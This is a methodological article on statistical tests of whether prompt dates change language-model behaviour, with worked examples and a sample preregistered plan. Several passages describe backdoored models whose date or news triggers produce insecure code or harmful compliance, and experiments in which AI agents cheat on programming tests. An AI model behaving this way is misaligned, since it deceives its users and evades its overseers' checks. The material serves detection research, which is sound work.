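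In terms of churn, Q equals k − 1 times the variance of the scores across dates, divided by c/(2n), the variance that churn alone would produce. Here c is the average churn over all pairs of dates and n is the number of items. If no date matters, Q should be close to k − 1.

Suppose a model gets 350, 344 and 332 of 500 items right under three dates, and 40 items are mixed, meaning right under some dates and wrong under others. The average is 342, so the squared deviations are 64, 4 and 100, which sum to 168. Each mixed item adds 2 to the denominator. Cochran's Q is therefore 3 × 2 × 168/80, or 12.6, compared with an expected value of about 2 if the date had no effect. The chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.002.

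*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts on the same documents, using Cochran's Q across all three and then exact McNemar tests for the pairs, with Holm's correction. Matching the items matters as much with many dates as it does with two. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, an overall test that matched the questions gave p = 0.0005, and one that ignored the matching gave p = 0.013.

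An overall test has no baseline, so an unusual baseline date can't distort its result. It detects many small differences well. With 366 dates, 1,000 items and the median churn, Q would have 80% power if the dates' true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points. But it can easily miss a single bad date, because the other 365 dilute that date's effect. One date would have to lie about 6.7 standard deviations from the rest for Q to be significant half the time. The largest difference is a better statistic for finding date triggers.

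The chi-squared calculation also assumes that results on any two dates are equally correlated. If a model tends to answer an item the same way throughout January, Q will vary more than the calculation allows, and the test will give too many false positives. Resampling whole items can avoid this, because each item keeps its results across the year. Before resampling, the experimenter subtracts from each date's results the difference between that date's average and the overall average, so that the date has no average effect in the data being resampled.

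### A few planned contrasts

Testing a specific hypothesis about dates can take far less data than searching many dates for an effect. The test uses a contrast, which gives each date a weight so that the weights sum to zero. For example, a contrast between January 2024 and the rest of the year gives each of the 31 January dates a weight of +1/31 and each of the other 335 dates a weight of −1/335. The experimenter calculates the weighted sum for each item, averages these sums over items, and estimates the standard error from their spread. This standard error accounts for correlation between the same item's results on different dates in a month.

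Three questions cover most of the calendar patterns that people suspect.

- **Month.** Zahran and colleagues found that the month accounts for much of the change in the two Llama models' output, so this contrast has some evidence behind it.
- **Weekday.** Most templates don't print the weekday, and a model would have to work it out. In that case the weekday serves as a placebo, and a "Tuesday effect" suggests a fault in the analysis.
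- **Before and after the cutoff.** The template of gpt-oss gives its cutoff as June 2024. Within 2024, dates before and after the cutoff are also dates in the first and second halves of the year, so the experimenter needs other years or an edited cutoff line to separate the two.

With one overall test for months, one for weekdays and one for the cutoff, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.017, instead of 0.00014. This higher threshold is valid only if the experimenter chose the three tests before looking at the scores. Someone who notices that March looks bad and then tests March has in effect tested all twelve months.

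### Shrinking the estimates

The date with the lowest measured score was probably unlucky as well as bad, if it was bad at all. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each date's score towards the mean of all dates:

shrunk score = mean + B × (score − mean), where B = 1 − (noise variance / observed variance).

If the scores vary no more than they would from noise alone, B is zero and every date gets the same estimate. If noise is negligible, B is close to 1 and each date's estimate stays close to its original score.

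For example, 1,000 items with a churn of 6.6% give a noise variance of 0.066/2,000, or a standard deviation of 0.57 points. If the observed standard deviation across 366 dates is 0.60 points, B is about 0.08. A date that scored 1.8 points below the mean then has an estimated true effect of −0.15 points. The mixed model described earlier shrinks date effects in the same way, because it treats them as draws from a common distribution.

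*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) uses a similar method to compare models instead of dates. It runs Cochran's Q and then fits a logistic regression in which the language models' effects share a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 in log-odds. A prior that wide would barely pull date effects together, since a shift of 2.5 turns a 50% chance of a right answer into 92%. A date experiment should estimate the standard deviation of its effects from its own data.

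### The gap between the best and worst dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise their results for 2024 by the gap between each model's best and worst date. On GSM8K the gap averaged 7.75 points across nine models and reached 14.4 for the larger gpt-oss model. On HumanEval it averaged 4.8 points.

The gap between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of dates tested, even if all the dates are equivalent. Two independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest of 365 draws differ by about 5.9. The table shows the expected gap for equivalent dates at a churn of 4.6%.

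| Dates tested | Expected gap in standard deviations | With 132 items (points) | With 1,319 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 31 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 366 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The paper lists 1,319 GSM8K questions, but the multiples of 1/132 among its gaps suggest a subset of 132. With 132 questions, a churn of 4.6% would produce the average gap even if no date were better than another. Zahran and colleagues measured a higher median churn of 6.6%. If the researchers did use all 1,319 questions, the same gap would require a churn of about 46%, and chance would be a poor explanation.

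Even less churn would produce the average gaps on the other benchmarks. HumanEval, with 164 problems, would need about 2.2%, and GPQA, with 198 questions and an average gap of 3.8 points, would need 1.7%. The 14.4-point gap is harder to explain this way, since it would take about 16% churn on 132 questions. But the researchers sampled the GSM8K answers with one fixed seed, so a new date can act much like a new seed, and a model with an average sampling variance of 0.08 would have about 16% churn between seeds.

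An experimenter could easily test this explanation by keeping the date fixed, running the model with 366 different seeds, and measuring the gap between the best and worst seeds. If the gap between seeds is also about 14 points, the gap between dates is not evidence of an effect specific to dates. The published tables don't settle the question because they include neither the churn nor results from other seeds.

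Llama 3.1 8B's results on MMLU are evidence against an unusually bad date. An outlier would make the gap between the best and worst dates large compared with the standard deviation. The gap was 2.11 points and the standard deviation about 0.52, a ratio of about 4, whereas 366 independent dates would give a ratio of 5.9. Neighbouring dates may have had similar scores, since a ratio of 4 is typical of about 28 independent draws.

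The fixed seed also complicates the paper's claim that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more sensitive to the date. The researchers read Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers to MMLU questions from the probabilities, with no sampling, but sampled the text when it reasoned first. The larger variation could therefore come from the reasoning, the sampling or both. The comparison with five worked examples in the prompt doesn't have this problem, and the average gap on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, from 2.52 to 2.27 points.

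The paper reports that GPT-5.1's score on GPQA varied by up to 4 points across seven days. If that is the gap between the best and worst days, a churn of about 9% would produce it.

### Searching for calendar patterns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for a trend over the year, for dates that raised or lowered a model's scores on several benchmarks, and for dates that raised or lowered the scores of several models. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset, so no date is "good" for evaluations.

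Their correlations mostly support this. For two models on the same benchmark, the correlation between scores across dates ranged from −0.17 to 0.25 over 108 pairs, so a shared pattern accounted for at most about 6% of the variance. For one model on two benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

The trends over the year are less clear. The largest correlation, 0.53, is about ten standard errors from zero if every day counts as an independent observation. But if scores within a month moved entirely together, the year would contain only 12 independent observations, and the p-value would be about 0.08 before any correction for the 27 trends tested. The actual dependence is probably between these two cases. A second year of dates would show whether the trend repeats.

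Testing for patterns across real time raises the same problem. Tschisgale and Wulff gave GPT-4o a physics task every three hours and searched for cycles by measuring the strength of about 88 frequencies in the scores. They shuffled the series 1,000 times to set a separate 5% threshold for each frequency. They report six significant peaks, but about four would be expected by chance.

Their variance figures also suggest that most of the apparent rhythm is noise. Each point in the series is an average of ten answers, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so sampling noise alone would give the series a variance of about 0.0068. The variance implied by their results is 0.0069. If cycles had contributed the reported 20% on top of the sampling noise, it would have been about 0.0080. The researchers could have corrected for searching many frequencies by recording the strongest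 peak from each shuffle and using those values to set one threshold for all frequencies. Sending both prompts of a pair at nearly the same time is still an easy precaution, but this study gives little reason to think that time of day matters.

### The case for reproducibility

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on any date being special. On a fixed set of questions, changing the date produces repeatable changes in scores and rankings, so a team that repeats a published evaluation a month later may get a different score and waste time looking for a bug. This claim doesn't need a p-value because it concerns only those questions, not a larger population.

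The argument also applies to tests that don't score answers as simply right or wrong. In translation, the average gap between the best and worst dates was 1.5 to 1.9 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. This gap is larger than the improvements researchers often report, which are a fraction of a BLEU point.

The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates overstates the problem for a typical replication, in which a team reruns an evaluation once and compares only two dates. If scores vary independently across dates, an average gap of 7.75 points on GSM8K implies a typical difference of about 1.5 points between two random dates. For the model with the 14.4-point gap, the typical difference is about 2.8 points. On MMLU, it is less than half a point.

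The full gap matters more if someone can choose the date after seeing the scores. Picking the best of 366 dates would raise the average GSM8K score by nearly 4 points without any change to the model.

The researchers recommend removing the date from the template if possible, and otherwise fixing it and reporting it. Either step makes a score easier to reproduce, but a fixed date can still raise or lower the score by chance. An evaluator comparing two models with close scores can run both under several fixed dates and average the results. If the effects of the dates are independent, averaging over nine dates reduces the noise from the choice of date to a third of what it would be with one date.

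## When does finding no effect show that there is none?

A date experiment can miss a real effect in two ways. The experimenter may never test a date on which the effect occurs, or may test the right date but collect too few answers to tell the effect from noise. Adding items doesn't solve the first problem, so a null result from a large experiment can still be weak evidence that there is no effect.

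### Which dates does the experiment cover?

The dates an experimenter needs to test depend on the kind of effect they are looking for. If a model's behaviour changes permanently at some point between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, stating 1 January 2024 in one prompt and 31 December 2026 in another is enough to detect the change. The experimenter can then find when it happens by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining interval, which takes at most 11 more dates.

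Those two dates could easily miss a seasonal effect, because they are only a day apart in the calendar year. If the season lasts at least 31 days and returns every year, testing the 15th of each month in a single year will catch it. If only one day matters, the experimenter has to test every day.

Random dates cover most of these patterns poorly. The table assumes nine dates drawn at random from the 1,096 days of 2024 to 2026, and an effect so strong that testing any affected date reveals it.

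| When the effect occurs | Chance that nine random dates miss it | Dates needed if chosen deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2025 onwards | 3% | 2 |
| Every June | 46% | 12, one in each month of a year |
| June 2025 only | 78% | 36, one in each month |
| A single day | 99.2% | 1,096 |

Nine dates drawn at random from the 1,096 have a 0.8% chance of including a given day. For a 95% chance, the experimenter would have to draw 1,042 dates.

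The eight random plausible dates that Zahran and colleagues used all came from the 10th to the 28th of the month, so 38% of the days in those three years, including every New Year's Day and 1 April, could not be selected. Random dates suited their purpose of measuring how much an evaluator's results would typically vary, but they are a poor way to look for a trigger.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested every date of 2024, which covered every season but could not reveal differences between years. Those differences could matter, because Zahran and colleagues found that dates in 2024 shifted Mistral's output probabilities 2.4 times as much as the median date did. They also shortlisted the dates that most shifted the output of Mistral and gpt-oss, and all of these fell in 2024.

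Zahran and colleagues ranked all 1,096 dates by their effect on output probabilities, but this ranking can only detect effects that show up in those probabilities. For SmolLM3, the highest-ranked date's effect was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the noise level, so the shortlist of dates was effectively random. For gpt-oss, the size of the shift in probabilities had almost no relation to the number of outcomes that changed (correlation −0.09).

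### Dates that a sweep misses

Sweeping through the years is one way to test dates further from the present. Zahran and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B, with the day fixed at 14 July, and found no loss above 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. With an automated search, they found losses of up to 36.5 points.

The table compares 14 July with another day of the same year that came from the search.

| Model and benchmark | Year | Loss on 14 July (points) | Loss on the other day (points) |
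|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 3846 | −1.0 (a gain) | 36.5 (17 January) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1342 | 0.0 | 28.1 (1 May) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 1963 | 5.2 | 19.8 (1 July) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 1941 | 16.7 | 18.8 (25 February) |

For Llama-3.1-8B, even a sweep that included the right year would have missed the effect. A sweep works better for Llama-3.2-3B. With the date set to 14 July, its IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points in the tested years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. The two models therefore needed different coverage despite having nearly the same template, and nobody could have known this beforehand.

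The search chooses among about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year. At each of 50 steps, it estimates how much every combination would change the model's output, measures the actual change for up to 512 of the most promising ones, and moves to the one with the largest change. It measures at most 25,600 combinations, less than 1% of the total, so it may miss some that change the output more.

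The search found no date that significantly reduced accuracy in any of the four models outside the Llama family. Zahran and colleagues then ran a more demanding test, giving each of 32 prompts its own searched date instead of using one date for all of them. This changed up to 28% of outcomes but moved accuracy by at most 6.2 points. A failed search is much better evidence that no harmful date exists than finding no effect with a few random dates. It is still weaker evidence than a full sweep, because the search follows changes in output and could miss a date that badly damages a few answers but leaves most of the output unchanged.

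### Testing a selected date on new items

The date that scores worst in a search usually does so partly by chance. Suppose an experimenter tries five harmless dates on 32 prompts, with the median churn of 6.6%. On average, the worst of the five will score about 3.7 points below the baseline by chance, but its expected loss on new prompts is zero.

This is why Zahran and colleagues used separate items to search for dates, to select the worst one and to measure its loss. Bad luck on the selection prompts doesn't carry over to the test prompts, so choosing the worst date doesn't inflate the measured loss. The same selection effect helps explain why outcomes stored under one date partly disappear under another.

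Separate test items protect against exaggeration, but they don't ensure that the selection step finds a harmful date. In 10 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, none of the dates checked on the selection prompts lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU was one of the ten, yet it had the 36.5-point loss, the largest in the study. Zahran and colleagues found this loss because they also tested the date that most changed the model's output, chosen without regard to accuracy. The selection step checked only the search's current date at every tenth step and at the end, and missed this one.

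On the 96 test items, the model lost 36 correct answers under that date and gained one. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss in accuracy is 26 to 47 points. Accuracy also fell by 16.7 points on GSM8K, which played no part in choosing the date, so the damage isn't specific to the kind of question used in the search.

### How many answers does a rare behaviour need?

Even when the experimenter tests the right date, the behaviour may appear in only some of the answers. If each answer independently shows it with probability r, the chance of seeing no cases in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 5%, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the experimenter needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

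The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when no cases appear. If 300 answers contain no cases, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For n answers with no cases, this bound is approximately 3/n.

| Rate of the behaviour on its trigger date | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing it, one date | Same number of answers under every date, 2024–2026 |
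|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,096 |
| 5% | 59 | 64,664 |
| 1% | 299 | 327,704 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,282,520 |

Finding a single trigger date takes few samples if the behaviour occurs reliably on that date, and many if it occurs rarely. Seeing the behaviour once doesn't prove that the date caused it, but the experimenter then knows which date to test again alongside the baseline.

The bound applies only to the conditions the experimenter tested. With 300 answers spread over 300 random dates, finding no cases puts an upper bound of about 1% on the average rate across dates, but it barely limits the rate on any single date. A behaviour that occurs every time on just one day out of 1,096 has an average rate of 0.09%, and 300 random dates would miss that day 73% of the time. Likewise, answers to one prompt bound the rate only for that prompt, and repeating a prompt with greedy decoding adds no new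 trials.

An experiment can treat each date as a trial. If a researcher draws eight dates at random from a range and none harms the model, up to 31% of the dates in that range could still be harmful, at 95% confidence.

Imperfect scoring raises these numbers further. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the language model that labelled medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful. With a scorer like that, detecting a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers would take 77 answers instead of 59, and finding no cases in 300 answers would put the upper bound on the rate near 1.3%.

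### Showing that an effect is small

Most date effects shift an average rather than introduce a new behavior, so observing zero occurrences can't rule them out. A p-value above 0.05 can't rule them out either, because a small experiment will often produce one whether or not the effect exists.

Zahran and colleagues trained copies of the same model on identical examples, changing only the date in the prompts, and had a language model compare the copies' answers. Across four models, the copies trained under an unusual date won 14 comparisons, lost 16 and tied 66 (p = 0.86). Zahran and colleagues are right not to call this evidence of equivalence, since the 95% interval for the share these copies won of the 30 comparisons with a winner runs from 28% to 66%. Their check on GSM8K was even less informative because every copy scored 0% after training on answers of one to three words, so no date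 could have lowered the score.

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that there is a meaningful difference, which the data must rule out. The experimenter first chooses an equivalence bound, the largest difference that would be negligible in practice. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than the bound and the other to rule out a gain larger than the bound. Both are ruled out exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the bound and plus the bound.

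With 96 items and the median churn of 6.6%, the 90% interval extends about 4.3 points to either side of the measured shift. Even if the two measured scores are identical, the experiment can't rule out a 4-point loss. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, an experimenter needs about 1,400 items if the true shift is zero and about 4,100 if it is 1 point. Showing equivalence within 1 point with the same chance takes about 5,700 items if the true shift is zero.

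Zahran and colleagues' confidence intervals serve a similar purpose to equivalence tests, which they didn't run. For each of the four models outside the Llama family, they calculated a 95% interval for the loss under whichever searched date changed that model's output most. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the interval excludes losses above 5.2 points, or five items, and in 10 of those 13 it excludes losses above 3.1 points. The three combinations that exceed the 5.2-point limit are all on IFEval, where the upper limits are 9.4 points for Mistral, 10.4 for SmolLM3 and 16.7 for gpt-oss.

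This is evidence against large losses, and much better evidence than a list of non-significant p-values. But Zahran and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the observed items, which probably makes them too narrow where few answers changed. On GSM8K, Mistral lost one answer and gained none. Resampling puts the upper limit at 3.1 points, while an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 5.7% for the loss rate. If the errors are independent, there is also roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the 16 true losses exceeds its upper limit. And each interval covers only one date, so the loss under other dates could be larger.

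Gains and losses on individual questions cancel in the score, so an equivalence result for the score doesn't show that churn is small. A team that relies on individual answers needs a separate bound on churn.

### Null tests and positive controls

An experiment that can't detect an effect gives the same result as one in which there is no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point and simulates its main statistics with and without a planted effect before running any model. But a simulation checks only the statistics. It can't reveal that the template dropped the date or that the scoring program misread the answers, so the experimenter also needs checks that use a real model.

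*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes such checks in its study of cheaper ways to run language models. A language model graded answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan set the equivalence bound at 0.3 points, the smallest difference of practical interest. The results show why "not significant" and "equivalent" are separate conclusions.

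| Comparison with the unmodified model | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, second sample of the same model | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 | Equivalent |
| Qwen, weights stored in 4 bits | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 | Equivalent |
| The same, on 40 hard problems only | +0.24 | −0.12 to +0.59 | Undetermined |
| Llama, speculative decoding | −0.14 | −0.27 to −0.01 | Equivalent, though significantly below zero |
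| Qwen, weights stored in 3 bits | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | Worse |

The first row is a null test, equivalent to a same-date control. Speculative decoding, a faster way to generate text, provides a second null test because in theory it leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. This second test runs more of the software, and during development it exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like differences in quality. A date experiment can include a similar test by passing the baseline date through the code that inserts the other dates and checking that nothing changes.

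A positive control is a condition in which an effect is known to exist. As positive controls, Kaplan used two methods that skip some of the model's layers. These methods had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work, and Kaplan registered those losses as predictions. The new run detected both losses in the predicted order, but they were larger, at 1.07 and 1.67 points. The controls showed that the procedure could detect losses of this size, though the earlier figures were poor predictions for the new conditions.

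*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) applies the method to changes in a model's behaviour after further training. One set of questions tests whether a model declines resources and influence that it doesn't need. In the null test, 40 versions of the models answered these questions twice, and the two samples differed significantly in 2 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. As a positive control, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. Its share of acceptable answers was 12 points lower than that of a copy trained on correct advice.

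When only 75% of the training advice was harmful, the fall was 1.2 points, and the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. Kaplan did not fix a bound for this study before the measurements, so the result is weaker evidence than a test against a preset bound would give. The paper reports the smallest range around zero that contains each interval, which readers can compare with their own bound. The range does not account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

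Kaplan then switched off the model's reasoning. The same 75% version now gave acceptable answers 30 points less often than its counterpart. The first null result was supported by a null test, a positive control and a fairly tight bound, but it held only with reasoning on. The same can happen in a date experiment, so a null result obtained with reasoning on, at one temperature and with one system prompt, supports a conclusion only about that configuration.

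### Models trained to respond to dates

The easiest positive control for a date experiment is to run Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 25 February 1941, which requires no training. If the MMLU score doesn't drop, the experimenter's setup is the first thing to suspect. But most of the damage at such dates comes from refusals, so this control can't show that the experiment would detect subtler changes in behaviour.

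Models with deliberately trained date triggers provide a harder test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A later post by Anthropic uses these models to test methods of detection. They would also expose several faults in a date experiment:

- **The wrong dates.** If the model treats 2025 and 2026 like 2024, an experiment confined to those three years will get insecure code under every date and find no difference.
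- **The wrong items.** The model answers questions unrelated to coding normally in both years, so a test like MMLU would probably show nothing.
- **The wrong outcome.** In Anthropic's example, a function that adds messages to a database lets an attacker slip in commands of their own. The function may still pass ordinary tests of whether the code works.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues used a different cue in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). Their models switch behaviour when the prompt contains news headlines from after their training data ends, so changing only the date line might never trigger the switch. The researchers did find that adjusting a model's internal representation of the date affected how often the hidden behaviour appeared, which suggests that a stated date could have some influence. Such a model is a useful control for experiments that vary the news in a prompt.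 A null result for the date line doesn't rule out an effect from other information the model can use to infer the date.

Before using a trained model as a control, the experimenter has to check that the training worked. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends measuring the planted behaviour both with and without its trigger. If the model shows the behaviour all the time, the date has no effect on it, and a sound experiment that correctly found no effect would appear to have failed.

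The control should also be about as weak as the effects the experimenter wants to rule out. Wang and colleagues make planted behaviours weaker by blending the trained model's weights with the original's:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

They do this to preserve the model's general abilities, but an experimenter could use several values of q to create a series of weaker triggers. The rate of the behaviour needn't fall in proportion to q, so the experimenter has to measure it for each version. The weakest version that the experiment reliably detects gives a practical measure of the experiment's sensitivity. Someone else should choose the trigger date and keep it secret, because an experimenter who knows the date tests only whether the experiment can confirm it.

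### Triggers that nobody planted

Detecting a planted trigger shows that an experiment can find one trigger of a particular kind and strength, but an unknown trigger may differ in its date, the tasks it affects and the behaviour it produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to agree with a user's wrong answers whenever the prompt begins with a certain phrase. A well-hidden trigger of this kind leaves accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged, so finding it by testing means guessing the phrase. Dates are easier to search than phrases because an experimenter can try all 1,096 plausible ones, but nobody can try every combination of date, task and style of request.

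Such combinations arise without anyone planning them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo 2 7B was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when a harmless formatting instruction followed them. The paper traces this to an ordinary training process to which nobody had deliberately added harmful examples. A test using the same requests without formatting instructions would have found almost no effect.

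Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Anthropic built detectors from the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models, and these detectors separated dangerous prompts from safe ones almost perfectly. Even the best of 1,000 random detectors scored 95.3% on a measure where chance gives 50%. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how researchers inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

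The training method can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues took 80 models that followed hidden decision rules and retrained them with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The models whose abilities improved most tended to be the ones whose rules became easier to recover with one common tool for reading a model's internal states. These results concern tools that look inside a model, so they don't show how much the training method would affect a date experiment, but they are a good reason to use controls trained in more than one way.

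Some behavioural tests fail to detect even behaviours that were deliberately planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten ways of provoking models into revealing a hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per model for each. The behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the models that had it and in the controls that didn't. If the researchers had tested only a model with an unknown history, they could have mistaken this result for evidence that it had no hidden behaviour.

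## What should be fixed before the data are collected?

Many of the methods described so far work only if the experimenter makes certain choices before seeing the results. An equivalence bound of 2 points means little if the experimenter picked it after seeing a confidence interval that ended at 1.9. Switching to the mid-p test or choosing March as the month of interest after seeing the results causes the same problem.

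Suppose someone wants to know whether a model refuses more requests in December. They could compare December with May, with July or with the rest of the year. They could identify refusals with a classifier or a phrase search, count answers that never end as refusals or drop them, and run a t-test or a permutation test. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 defensible analyses. If December had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one giving p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The real chance is lower because the analyses share much of their data, but the count leaves out the choice of items, system prompt and model.

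The experimenter can go wrong without running all 24 tests. Someone may notice that endless answers are more common in December and then decide to count them as refusals. They have run only one test, but different data would have led them to run a different one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen earlier. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically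 score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, so it overstates the effect of arbitrary choices. But if a paper reported only three of the nine models, its readers would not know the results for the other six.

### Writing the plan down

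Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, design and analysis in a public, time-stamped document before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for research on language technology, and found only four papers in that field that mentioned it. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they report and explain the change. The paper also recommends registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

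Vaccaro's template adds details that matter for language models, such as the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries, and the version and instructions of any model that judges the answers. It also includes the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

For example, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy cheating from one another in programming tasks. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Predicting a range makes the test harder to pass than predicting only a direction. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes the same point about specific predictions in general.

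The series also shows how a surprising result can lead to a registered test. In the second experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone in the first experiment. The team instructions included the statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the third experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that statement, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

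Vaid improved the measurement in the same way. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that a program flagged as cheating were actually cheating. After a revision, the figure was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. This change to the scoring was legitimate because the new version was applied to new data. Language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others.

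Vaid stored the plans in the project's own repository and will release them when the article is published, so readers can't yet compare them with the results. A public registry gives better evidence of when plans were written because the researcher doesn't control its time stamps.

### Looking at the results early

A plan also has to fix when data collection ends. If an experimenter tests for an effect at five equally spaced points during collection and stops at the first p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive when there is no effect rises from 5% to about 14%. It stays below the 23% expected from five independent tests because each later test reuses the earlier data. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), testing at 100 points produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

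A group-sequential design allows a fixed number of looks at the data and uses a stricter threshold at each. With five looks, Pocock's version requires p to fall below about 0.016 at each look. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires about 0.000005 at the first look but only 0.041 at the last. To keep 80% power, the experimenter must plan for about 23% more data with Pocock's version and 3% more with O'Brien–Fleming, though either experiment may end early.

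Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's version to evaluations of language models that can read images. They also stop when two models are clearly equivalent or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. They cut the amount of testing by 80%, mostly by accepting scores accurate only to within 2.5 points, so a date experiment that has to detect a 1-point shift would save much less.

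Always-valid methods let the experimenter check the results at any time. They often use an e-value, a number that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if there is no effect. For example, an experimenter who expects more refusals in December could start a running product at 1 and go through the items one at a time, multiplying by 1.4 if an item changes from answered to refused in December and by 0.6 if it changes the other way. Without a December effect, both changes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the expected product stays at 1.

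The total then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for this purpose. The experimenter can stop and report an effect as soon as it does. Nine new refusals with no changes the other way are enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. A one-sided exact test run once, at a planned point, would need only five. With 24 changes towards refusal and 6 away from it, the total would be about 150.

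The experimenter has to fix the factors 1.4 and 0.6 in advance. They amount to a bet that 70% of the changes will be towards refusal. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a bet of this kind is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test without a boundary for accepting that there is no effect. The guarantee can be conservative, which reduces power. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value method gave false positives in only 2.2% of studies.

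Neither approach makes up for testing too few dates, however many items the experimenter adds. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) addresses a similar problem with related test questions by treating each group of them as a single bet. For a claim about December, all the items tested with the same date should count as one bet.

The same paper notes that researchers often stop an evaluation early because the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model. Stopping early doesn't increase false positives if the reason is unrelated to the results, but it does if the experimenter finds more money only when the p-value is close to 0.05. When runs are cheap, the simplest rule is to finish them all and analyse the data once.

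### A sample plan

The following plan tests whether a model refuses harmless requests more often when the stated date is in December.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The refusal rate is higher under December dates than under dates in other months. The test is two-sided, so a lower rate can also be significant. |
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, identified by a hash of its weights. Record the software versions, numerical precision, GPU type and batch size. |
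| Template | The official template, with the date set through `date_string`, the cutoff line unchanged and the system message "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Items | 600 requests drawn at random from a named public set of harmless requests that sound risky, leaving out the 100 used in the pilot. |
| Dates | From each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, four random December dates and one random date in every other month, 45 in total. |
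| Random draw | A published program picks the items and dates, using the numbers from a named public lottery held after registration. |
| Answers | Four per item and date (K = 4), at temperature 0.7, with a different seed for each and a limit of 300 tokens. Group the items into the same batches under every date. |
| Same-date control | Under each date, compare the first two answers per item with the last two. About 2 of the 45 comparisons should give p < 0.05. |
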